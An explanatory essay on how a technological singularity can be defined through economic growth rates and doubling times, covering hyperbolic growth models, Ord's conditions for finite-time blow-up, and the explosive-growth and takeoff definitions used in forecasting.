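# Defining a technological singularity by growth rates, and whether very fast doubling could last

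## Meanings of "singularity" and the arithmetic of doubling

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, and usually the economy with it, changes far faster than ever before. Most people who use the term expect machine intelligence to cause it. Sandberg quotes two early statements of the idea in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which then do the same. Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the idea in a 1993 essay, and Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized it.

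In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because its value becomes infinite, and some critics dismiss the technological singularity on that ground. Hut (2017), an astrophysicist, argues in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* that a prediction of infinity only ever shows that the model behind it has failed. For example, the first model of the atom had electrons circling the nucleus like planets, but calculations showed that they would crash into it in far less than a second. Physicists concluded that they needed a better theory, and eventually developed quantum mechanics. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, writes in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that he knows of no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence ever to improve infinitely fast. *Against The Singularity* predicts that physical limits will be reached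 first.

These objections to infinity are correct, but most of the people they are aimed at don't predict infinite progress. It is one of nine meanings of "singularity" on Sandberg's list, and he adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes the infinity will happen; modellers typically expect their equations to stop matching reality before then. Kurzweil considered growth laws that reach infinity and, by Sandberg's account, tentatively ruled them out because infinite information seemed so unlikely. Even a hostile essay, *The Singularity is Nonsense*, grants that Vinge took his metaphor from physics. He meant that forecasts fail near the event, much as physical theory fails at the centre of a black hole.

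Recent usage is looser still. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained as technology that can improve itself. In November Elon Musk welcomed the world to the singularity, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yann LeCun replied that there are still no cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Neither Musk nor LeCun was talking about infinity. *Against The Singularity* rightly argues that so much redefinition leaves critics without a fixed claim to address.

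### Which meanings concern growth

Six of the nine meanings in Sandberg's survey describe a quantity that grows. "Accelerating change", Kurzweil's sense, is exponential or faster growth of technology, with the economy and society changing alongside. "Self-improving technology" means that better tools speed up the making of still better ones. "Intelligence explosion" is Good's feedback loop. In a "complexity disaster", everything becomes more interconnected, raising both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the rules. People who think growth follows an S-shaped curve use "inflexion point" for the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. Hut and Felten attack the sixth meaning, "infinite progress".

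The other three can happen without unusual growth. "Emergence of superintelligence" is the creation of something smarter than people. "Prediction horizon", Vinge's sense, is a point past which nobody can forecast. "Phase transition" is a shift to a new form of organisation, such as artificial minds succeeding humanity. Sandberg illustrates the emergence of superintelligence with a small model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Machine intelligence eventually passes the human level, and observers who pay attention only near that level see a sudden event, even though its growth has not accelerated.

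Robin Hanson, an economist, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that very rapid growth would not require superintelligence. He thinks machines that merely match people at most important mental tasks would be enough, because factories can make them far faster than families and schools can produce workers. He uses "singularity" to mean an overwhelming departure from earlier trends. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in a comment under Felten's essay. He granted that growth rates cannot rise forever, but said the useful question is whether the economy has room for them to reach 10% a year, or 100%, and that most people would consider a large enough rise a singularity.

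Not everyone would call rapid growth a singularity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist quoted in Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, objects that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." That is reasonable if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, since fast growth would be at most a symptom of one. But statisticians can measure a growth rate. A growth-rate definition specifies a quantity, a threshold for its growth, a minimum duration and a territory, and it doesn't require anything to become infinite.

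### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its current size, as with money in a bank account at a fixed interest rate. Felten explains two natural ways to state the speed of growth, as a percentage per year or as a doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. In his example, a bank account earning 1% a year doubles in about 70 years. A country's output doubles in about 23 years if it grows at 3% a year.

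The conversion takes one line. Write the yearly growth as a fraction r, so that 3% is 0.03. After t years the quantity has multiplied by (1 + r)^t. Setting that equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r) = 0.693 / ln(1 + r).

The denominator, ln(1 + r), is the continuous growth rate, which is the g in exp(gt). It measures the quantity's growth at each instant, as a share of its current size, before a year of compounding. The doubling time is therefore 0.693 divided by g.

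| Growth in one year | Continuous rate, per year | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.030 | 23 years | about 235 years |
| 19% | 0.174 | 4 years | 40 years |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 409,500% | 8.32 | 1 month | 10 months |

At ordinary growth rates, the annual percentage and the continuous rate are nearly the same number, and the popular rule of thumb for doubling time (divide 70 by the percentage) works well. At high rates the rule is inaccurate. For growth of 100% a year, it gives a doubling time of 0.7 years instead of one year. Reading a continuous rate as an annual percentage is also a mistake at these speeds. An economy with a continuous rate of 1 per year grows by 172% in a year, not 100%, and doubles in a little over eight months. Economists who write about AI often reserve the term "explosive growth"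 for growth in world output of at least 30% a year, the third row of the table.

Short doubling times lead to extreme growth because the doublings compound. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. Something that doubles every month doubles twelve times in a year and ends up 4,096 times as large, which explains the very large percentage in the last row. Long runs of doublings do happen in computing. In the version of Moore's Law that Felten uses, the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months. Over fifty years that makes 33 doublings, or growth of nearly ten-billion-fold.

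Arguments against fast growth often confuse how quickly an economy can double with how many times it can double. If a resource lets an economy become a thousand times larger and no more, it permits about ten doublings, whether they take 235 years or ten months. A factory that takes two years to build slows each doubling but doesn't limit how many there can be. Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural processes which look exponential always turn out to be S-curves, and that from the bend Kurzweil identifies, the growth still to come is only about ten times the growth already achieved. If Modis is right, a little over three doublings remain, but his argument alone doesn't rule out that they could be quick.

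### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

The next table follows three quantities that all start at 2.

| Year | Linear: adds 2 each year | Exponential: doubles each year | Super-exponential: squares itself each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | 4,294,967,296 |

The three columns match after one year, but they differ in how the doubling time changes. In the linear column it lengthens. Going from 2 to 4 takes one year, from 4 to 8 takes two, and from 8 to 16 would take four. In the exponential column it stays at one year. In the super-exponential column it keeps shrinking, with one doubling in the first year, two in the second, four in the third, and sixteen in the fifth, or about one every three weeks.

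Even the values in the last column are finite at every date. They come from a family of curves that Ord uses to show this, in which the rate of increase is proportional to the quantity times its logarithm. Such growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity. Other super-exponential curves reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

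Critics of the singularity sometimes confuse exponential growth with growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) derives the name from a function that shoots off toward infinity, in this case the rate of progress, but then describes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as an exponential trend, which would stay finite at every date. Hut makes a similar mistake when he moves from division by zero to a warning against extending exponentials such as Moore's Law. The warning is sound, but extending an exponential never leads to a division by zero.

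Enthusiasts show their own version of this confusion when they treat fast growth as accelerating growth. An economy that grew by 30% every year for a decade would end up nearly fourteen times as large, even though its growth rate never rose.

### How fast the world economy has doubled so far

Felten wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. Christiano, in a comment, offered human population as a counterexample, because its growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. The broad pattern is not in much doubt, but the figures are rough, especially for earlier periods.

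The most quoted estimates come from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which fitted exponential curves in two ways to a series for world product, the value of everything people produce, over the last two million years. Adding four curves together gave doubling times of 230,000 years for foraging, 860 years for farming and 15 years for industry, plus a 58-year curve with no obvious meaning. Letting three curves blend into one another gave 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The two models fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7% respectively, but their doubling times for industry differ by more than a factor of two. In the second model, the world is still approaching the 6.3-year doubling time. Hanson estimated that world product was actually doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and his later article in IEEE Spectrum rounds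 the doubling times for the three eras to a quarter of a million years, 900 years and 15 years.

The foraging figure is less precise than it looks. Genetic evidence suggests there were around 10,000 human ancestors two million years ago, and there were perhaps 4 million people when farming began. That 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings over two million years, or one about every 230,000 years. Nobody measured output; the economic historian Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson adapted, estimated world product from population, assuming that consumption per head had stayed roughly constant for most of history. An average between two distant dates also doesn't show whether growth was steady or came in bursts and collapses. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

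Ben Garfinkel is even more doubtful. In the discussion under his essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he suspects that foraging populations rose and fell mostly with human evolution and the climate, without a clear pattern. Population figures for most of the world are guesswork even between 1500 and 1800, and he recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. When he tested the figures up to 1700 for acceleration, he could not rule out plain exponential growth, but he put little weight on the result because the data are so bad. It therefore remains unclear whether growth sped up in a few jumps, as Hanson proposes, or more smoothly.

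The modern figure is much firmer. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew by about 3.7% a year, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Hanson's doubling time of 15 years corresponds to 4.7% growth, and 3% growth would mean a doubling time of 23 years. Roodman describes a conventional forecast for this century of 2.5% or less, which means a doubling every 28 years at best. In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Tom Davidson notes that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. He lists the gap between 30% growth and any rate yet observed among the objections to explosive growth. He does not think this settles the matter, because growth rose a great deal over the much longer history before those 120 steady years.

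Whether the world economy now doubles every 15 years or every 23 matters little for judging very fast growth. If it doubled every year, it would grow 15 to 23 times as fast as it does now, a smaller jump than the roughly 60-fold one from farming to industry. If it doubled every month, it would grow 180 to 280 times as fast, closer to the 250-fold jump Hanson estimates for the change from foraging to farming.

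## Growth to infinity in finite time, and why it fails as a test

Over the long run, the human economy has grown faster as it has become larger. In the simplest equation with that property, the economy's size reaches infinity at a definite date, and several well-known forecasts of a singularity's date come from that equation or similar ones.

### The power-law model

Let A be whatever is growing, such as population, economic output or the ability of machines. The model sets its rate of change to

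dA/dt = kA^r,

where k is a constant and the exponent r controls how strongly growth feeds on itself. (This r is unrelated to the yearly growth fraction in the doubling-time formula.) Dividing both sides by A gives the continuous growth rate:

g = kA^(r−1).

If r is 1, g stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, g falls as A grows. If r is above 1, g rises as A grows, so each doubling is quicker than the one before. With r = 2, doubling A doubles g. With r = 1.5, doubling A raises g by 41%.

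The date of the infinity follows from how g changes over time. Differentiating the last equation gives dg/dt = (r − 1)g², which means that 1/g falls by the same amount every year. Starting from a growth rate g0,

1/g = 1/g0 − (r − 1)t.

The right-hand side reaches zero after 1/((r − 1)g0) years, and at that moment both g and A are infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

If r = 2 and the growth rate g starts at 3% a year, 1/g starts at 33.3 and falls by one each year, so g becomes infinite after 33 years and four months.

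| Year | A, as a multiple of its start | Continuous growth rate, per year | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 16.7 years |
| 16.7 | 2 | 0.06 | 8.3 years |
| 25 | 4 | 0.12 | 4.2 years |
| 30 | 10 | 0.30 | 20 months |
| 33 | 100 | 3 | 2 months |
| 33.25 | 400 | 12 | 15 days |

Growth passes 30% a year at year 30, when A is only ten times its starting value and has grown by an average of 8% a year. So a quantity on this curve can meet a demanding growth threshold after just over three doublings, while its size and growth rate are still finite.

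How much A must grow before its growth becomes fast depends heavily on r. For any r above 1, the growth rate has risen tenfold once nine-tenths of the time to infinity has passed. By then A is ten times its starting value if r is 2, a hundred times if r is 1.5, and 10^100 times if r is 1.01. When r is 1.01, A takes 3,333 years to reach infinity, and its growth rate after the first century is still only 3.1% a year. Hardly any real quantity can grow by a factor of 10^100, so something that followed the equation with r at 1.01 would reach a limit long before its growth became fast. By contrast, an economy that doubled every month forever would never reach infinity.

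### Fitting the model to history

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that in most species a larger population means more competition for food and so slower growth, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may become better at feeding and protecting itself. In the best fit, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population (r was about 2.01), and the formula matched the estimates with a typical error of 7%. It reached infinity in 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, which they converted to Friday 13 November 2026 and put in the title.

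World population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to TVovermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. The formula gave that figure for 2004 and more than 200 billion for the start of 2026.

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, but the total population kept up with the formula for another quarter of a century. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the start of the shortfall at around 1993. Either way, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula was working long after the acceleration had ended.

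Von Foerster and colleagues thought the forecast was fairly safe because the date lay only 4% beyond their last observation, which is about right in calendar time. But population had doubled only about four times in the two thousand years they studied, and under the formula it would double infinitely many times in the next 68. They also hoped to prevent the outcome, and called for cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. IBTimes UK reports that the rate has since fallen to slightly less than half. So the forecast failed mostly because people chose to have fewer children before any shortage of food or space forced them to.

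The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use every invention, so technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population. He also assumed that population rises to whatever number the available technology can feed. Together, these assumptions make population's percentage growth rate proportional to its size, which is the power-law model with r = 2.

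When he tested this on data going back a million years, each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of additional yearly population growth. That relationship fits most of history, but for the 5.3 billion people alive in 1990 it implies growth of 2.8% a year, while the actual rate in the 1980s was 1.8%.

Kremer explained the gap by dropping the simple model's unrealistic assumption that population adjusts to new technology at once. People take time to have and raise children, so when technology improves quickly, population falls behind and income per person rises. At high incomes families have fewer children, and population growth declines. He was explaining a slowdown that had begun 25 years earlier, which is easier than predicting one. Still, he had some independent evidence for the part of his account in which larger populations speed up technological progress.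 Among societies that had no contact with each other, those with larger initial populations progressed faster.

David Roodman fitted a similar equation to world output instead of population, using a series from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks so that the model would generate many possible histories. He hoped this would make infinity possible but not inevitable, but it made almost no difference. His best estimate of r was 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinity was 2047, and the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10^69. That probability is calculated on the assumption that the equation is right, so it doesn't show how likely the equation is to be right.

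There are good reasons to doubt that it is. In his plainer account for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Roodman explains that he got his first figure for output by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, a standard allowance for bare subsistence. Most people lived near that level until 1800, so for most of the period he was fitting population history again. He also fitted the model to the data up to each date and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions, and all four figures since 1990 came out low. The industrial revolution was a sharper break than the model allows for, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. A smooth power law with r = 1.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that the world economy was growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. The actual average since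 2000 was 3.7%.

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He reads the projection as a sign that output could still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or could collapse. When he added natural resources to a simulated economy, it took off, used them up and crashed. He also thinks the last two centuries of steady growth are harder to explain than the acceleration before them. Standard models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. If every input, including technology, depends on how much the economy invests in it, steady growth almost never happens. This is a fair reason not to treat steady growth as the natural state of an economy, though it doesn't support any particular date.

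### Two types of growth explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) divide growth explosions into two types. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They read Vinge as predicting Type II, and Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, as predicting Type I.

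Full automation of goods production gives a Type I explosion in their model. If machines can do all the work, output equals the stock of machines multiplied by the level of technology, A. Suppose the economy reinvests a share s of its output, technology improves at a steady rate g, and machines don't wear out. Output then grows at g + sA. Since A rises exponentially, the growth rate eventually does too, but this can take a long time. If g is 2% a year and sA starts at 3%, growth takes about 112 years to reach 30% a year.

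Automating research as well can give a Type II explosion. More machines produce more ideas, and more ideas raise the output that pays for machines. If existing knowledge also makes new ideas easier to find, the whole loop behaves like the power-law model with r above 1. Aghion and colleagues show that infinity can arrive even when people still do some of the tasks, provided that other inputs can substitute for those tasks well enough. (One step in their published proof was wrong, but Philip Trammell, an economist, found the mistake and supplied a correct one.)

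Recent models still produce infinities. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns each task from data that production generates. With a fixed stock of machinery, the share of tasks that people do shrinks only slowly in the long run. When the economy can reinvest in more machinery, growth goes to infinity in finite time, even if extra data quickly lose their value and machinery wears out fast. Results like this show how readily an infinity appears when every input can feed back into the others without delay, but not how fast an economy of any particular size would grow.

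*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's survey of economic models, uses the same two types of explosion. It lists a permanent increase in the growth rate, like the one the Industrial Revolution brought, as a separate possibility. A jump from 3% a year to steady monthly doubling would therefore count as neither type of explosion, even though it would be the most drastic change in economic history.

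### When each round of feedback takes time

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, examines what it takes for growth to reach infinity in finite time. The paper is about AI that helps to build better AI, but the mathematics applies to any feedback loop.

He starts by replacing kA^r with any function f(A). If A is growing at speed f(A), a small increase dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb all the way to infinity is therefore

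t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting value of A to infinity.

If the total time for all of A's doublings is finite, and f(A) never falls to zero on the way, A reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The total is finite when f(A) is kA², because each doubling takes half as long as the last, but infinite when f(A) is kA, because every doubling takes equally long.

Growth can outpace every exponential and still stay finite at all times. If f(A) is A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, but the integral is still infinite. The quantity that squares itself each year grows in this way. The power-law model can't describe such growth, because it gives exponential growth at r = 1 and reaches infinity in finite time at any r above 1.

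Ord gives a reason why A log A might occur. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A. Kurzweil also preferred this form, and it appears in economics too. Roodman points out that the demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology can grow ever faster without reaching infinity in finite time. But the range of smooth equations that behave this way is narrow, because raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time.

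The gap becomes much wider once feedback takes time. An AI system can't help design its successor's successor until the successor is built. So Ord replaces smooth growth with separate rounds, each of which adds f(A) to A. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, successive rounds give 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The smooth version of the same equation would reach infinity by the end of the first round, but the stepped version never does, because a finite number of finite additions can't make an infinite total.

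Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy contains the same sequence in economic form. He imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and reinvests its output in all four. Each input rises from 1 to 2 to 6, and output rises from 1 to 4 to 36. He observes that continuing the calculation by hand will only produce very large numbers, because "time lags forestall infinities."

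What matters is how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. His main theorem states that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total;
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on. These lengths shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly shorter, the sum is finite, and A reaches infinity even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

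Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out the best-known example in 1985. Suppose that computers do all the research needed to double the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and the second takes one year. The third takes six months, and so on. Since

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4,

infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The example also shows how much the infinity demands. After ten doublings the next one would have to take 17 hours. After twenty it would have to take one minute, and in that minute somebody would have to design, build and install hardware twice as fast as the last. Ord adds that Moore's Law has needed more and more researchers and money to keep going, and that there are practical limits on how quickly manufacturers can bring out a new generation of chips.

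If the generation time has a minimum, growth never reaches infinity, but it can still be fast. Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's series could take less than three months. The first three doublings would still take two years, one year and six months. From then on, speed would double every three months, or grow sixteenfold a year, until it reached some other limit. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could well follow a similar path. Growth would accelerate while AI shortened the research cycle, settle into a fast exponential when the cycle could get no shorter, and finally level off. A test based on infinity puts Solomonoff's series and the version with a minimum in opposite categories, even though they are identical for the first three and a half years.

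Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each squaring in the squaring process counts as one round of feedback, the generation time stays at one year, but each round contains twice as many doublings as the last. The average doubling time therefore shrinks towards zero, as in Solomonoff's series, but A is finite at every date because each year contains a finite number of doublings.

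The two processes differ in how often the doubling time halves. In Solomonoff's series it halves after every doubling, so infinitely many doublings take only four years in total. In the squaring process it halves only once a year. Each year contains more doublings than the last, but they still take a whole year, so the total time grows without limit. A shrinking doubling time is enough for super-exponential growth, but a finite-time singularity requires it to shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings take a finite time.

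### How far to trust a model that ends in infinity

A model can be useful even if it ends in an impossible prediction. Exponential curves describe the early growth of many populations, although all of those populations eventually level off. Ord argues that hyperbolic curves should be judged the same way. A hyperbolic curve might fit for only a short time, but so much growth happens in that time that the curve could fit over a very large range of A. The 1960 population formula described two thousand years of population history quite well, even though running it backwards puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

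This is a good answer to Hut, who treats a prediction of infinity as proof that a model has failed. The model does fail at the infinite point, but in the example with r = 2, growth passes 30% a year when A is ten times its starting value, so the forecast of 30% growth depends only on the model holding up to there.

The defence doesn't show that any particular model will hold that far. The population formula broke down while growth was still modest, as actual population growth never exceeded 2.1% a year. Under a power law with Roodman's exponent and date, economic growth would pass 30% a year around 2041, when output would be about 16 times its 2019 level. Whether the world economy can follow such a curve for those four doublings depends on automation, energy, construction and much else that isn't in the equation.

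Some writers defend growth to infinity as a definition of a singularity. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) accepts that no real system can reach infinity, but points out that this definition avoids arguments about which threshold to use, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold. In his illustration, computers double in speed every 18 months and take about ten years to match human intelligence. They then take over their own design, with r = 2, and reach infinity in another 2.2 years.

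Ord identifies a further advantage of defining a singularity as growth to infinity, which is that people who disagree about the right scale for intelligence could still agree about whether it becomes infinite. If a measure of ability goes to infinity, so does its logarithm, whereas the logarithm of a measure that grows exponentially grows only linearly. Whether growth passes a threshold therefore depends on the scale, so anyone who uses a threshold has to say exactly what is supposed to grow.

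But some measures can become infinite without much happening. One of Ord's examples is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. That time goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%, which could happen on a narrow set of easy tasks.

A more serious problem is that nobody could ever check whether a process meets the blow-up condition, because the condition depends on how f(A) behaves all the way up to infinity, and any real record stops at some finite value. Two processes could match exactly until A had grown a trillionfold, even if only one of them led to a singularity. Even a steadily rising growth rate doesn't show that a singularity is coming. Ord shows that if some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is finite at every date, though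 many people would see the first three months as the start of a hyperbola. After a year, the measure would be more than doubling every month.

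## Definitions that set a growth rate and a duration

A growth-rate definition must specify four things before anyone can check it against real figures: the quantity that has to grow, such as output after inflation; the threshold growth rate; the minimum duration of growth at or above that rate; and the territory where it has to happen. "World output grows by at least 30% a year for ten years running" specifies all four. Most definitions in use leave at least one open, usually the duration.

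### Explosive growth

The usual threshold for explosive growth, more than 30% a year in gross world product, comes from Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. He describes this as about ten times the pace since 1900. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had used a slightly lower threshold, 20–30% a year, to define "transformative AI" by its effect on growth.

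Davidson gives no minimum duration, so a single year would be enough. If a disaster cut world output by 40% and output then rose by 50% the next year, the second year would count as explosive growth, even though output would still be 10% below its old level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, rule this out by counting a year only if world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They also assume that statistical agencies measure output, including the value of new products, at least as well as agencies in today's richest economies do.

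### A new growth mode

Hanson defines a singularity as a jump in the economy's growth rate, without setting a fixed percentage. In his account, the economy grows at a roughly steady rate for a long time. Then some faster process, at first a small part of the economy, becomes so important that the whole economy starts to grow at its pace. Hanson calls each period of steady growth a growth mode, and he estimates the speed of the next one from the size of past jumps.

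In the three-mode model Hanson prefers, growth sped up about 150-fold from animal brains to foraging societies, 250-fold with farming and 145-fold with industry. The last figure is larger than the 60-fold jump given earlier because the model's doubling time for industry, 6.3 years, is shorter than the actual one. Another jump in that 145- to 250-fold range would shorten the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

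Hanson calls the estimate "remarkably precise", but it rests on three ratios, one of which compares economic growth with the growth of brains. His four-curve model fits history almost as well and gives possible doubling times of 0.05 (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 and 4 years. He also tested the three-mode model on data up to 1900. This gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but dated the transition about 40 years too late. Industry was already well under way by 1900, so the test is weak evidence about whether the method can predict a mode that hasn't begun.

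### Which doubling comes first

Paul Christiano uses economic growth to define the speed of an AI "takeoff", the passage from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier classified takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one.

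AI Impacts searched history for exceptions to this pattern, meaning times when output doubled in n years without ever having doubled in 4n years before. It found two. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never previously doubled in as few as 4,000. The other case falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, though the figures are sparse. The industrial revolution doesn't qualify, because growth had been speeding up for centuries. *Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times of 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years for the period up to 1975, and the largest drop from one to the next is threefold.

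The test therefore measures how suddenly growth speeds up. A thousand-year doubling can count as fast, while an economy that reached monthly doubling in small steps would count as slow.

Output growth can speed up suddenly even if AI improves at a steady rate. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. In an example from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1% of human output to 100%. With a little growth in human output, total output also doubled over those four years, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is half of human output. Total output has then grown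 by only about 50% in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

### Rules for forecasting questions

Forecasting sites need rules that someone can apply decades later. Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130% of* (2020) measures growth against the earlier year with the highest GDP, as Erdil and Besiroglu do. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that no year before 2043 will meet the same threshold, and Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product will* collects forecasts on whether he will win. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single* is a play-money market on the same event.

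Other questions use different growth rates and durations. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at* (2020) requires growth of at least 30.0% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives, so a rebound from a crash could count. Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) has a low threshold and a long duration, while Manifold's *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* requires tenfold growth in a decade. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asks for one four-year doubling before 2050. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) is Christiano's test written as a forecasting question.

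Most of these definitions use economic output, despite objections in works such as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. An exception is METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with a question about world energy use doubling or halving in one year.

| Definition | Quantity, for the whole world | Threshold | Doubling time at the threshold | Minimum duration |
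|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Output | More than 30% a year | 2.6 years | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Output | More than 130% of every earlier year | 2.6 years | One year |
| Hanson | Output | A jump as large as earlier changes of mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | None given; foraging and farming lasted seven to nine doublings |
| Christiano, in AI Impacts | Output | Doubling in one year, with or without an earlier four-year doubling | 1 year and 4 years | One doubling |
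| WilliamKiely | Output | Doubling in four years | 4 years | Four years |
| Metaculus, ten-year average | Output | More than 6% a year | 11.9 years | Ten years |
| Manifold, tenfold growth | Output | Tenfold in ten years, or 26% a year | 3 years | Ten years |
| METR | Energy use | Doubling or halving in one year | 1 year | One year |

### Five invented series

The invented cases in the next table show where these definitions give different results. In each case, world output grows at 3% a year before and after the episode, except that the third series ends in a plateau. The tenfold test applies here to any ten-year period.

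| Series | Growth over the episode | 130% of every earlier year | Christiano's test | Ten-year average above 6% | Tenfold in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year at 35% | 1.35-fold | Yes | Neither doubling happens | No | No |
| Ten years at 12% | 3.1-fold | No | Neither doubling happens | Yes | No |
| Five yearly doublings, then a plateau | 32-fold | Yes | Fast | Yes | Yes |
| Ten years at 30% | 13.8-fold | Exactly on the line | Only the four-year doubling happens | Yes | Yes |
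| Doublings in 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 years | 16-fold | Yes, near the end | Only the four-year doubling happens | Yes | No |

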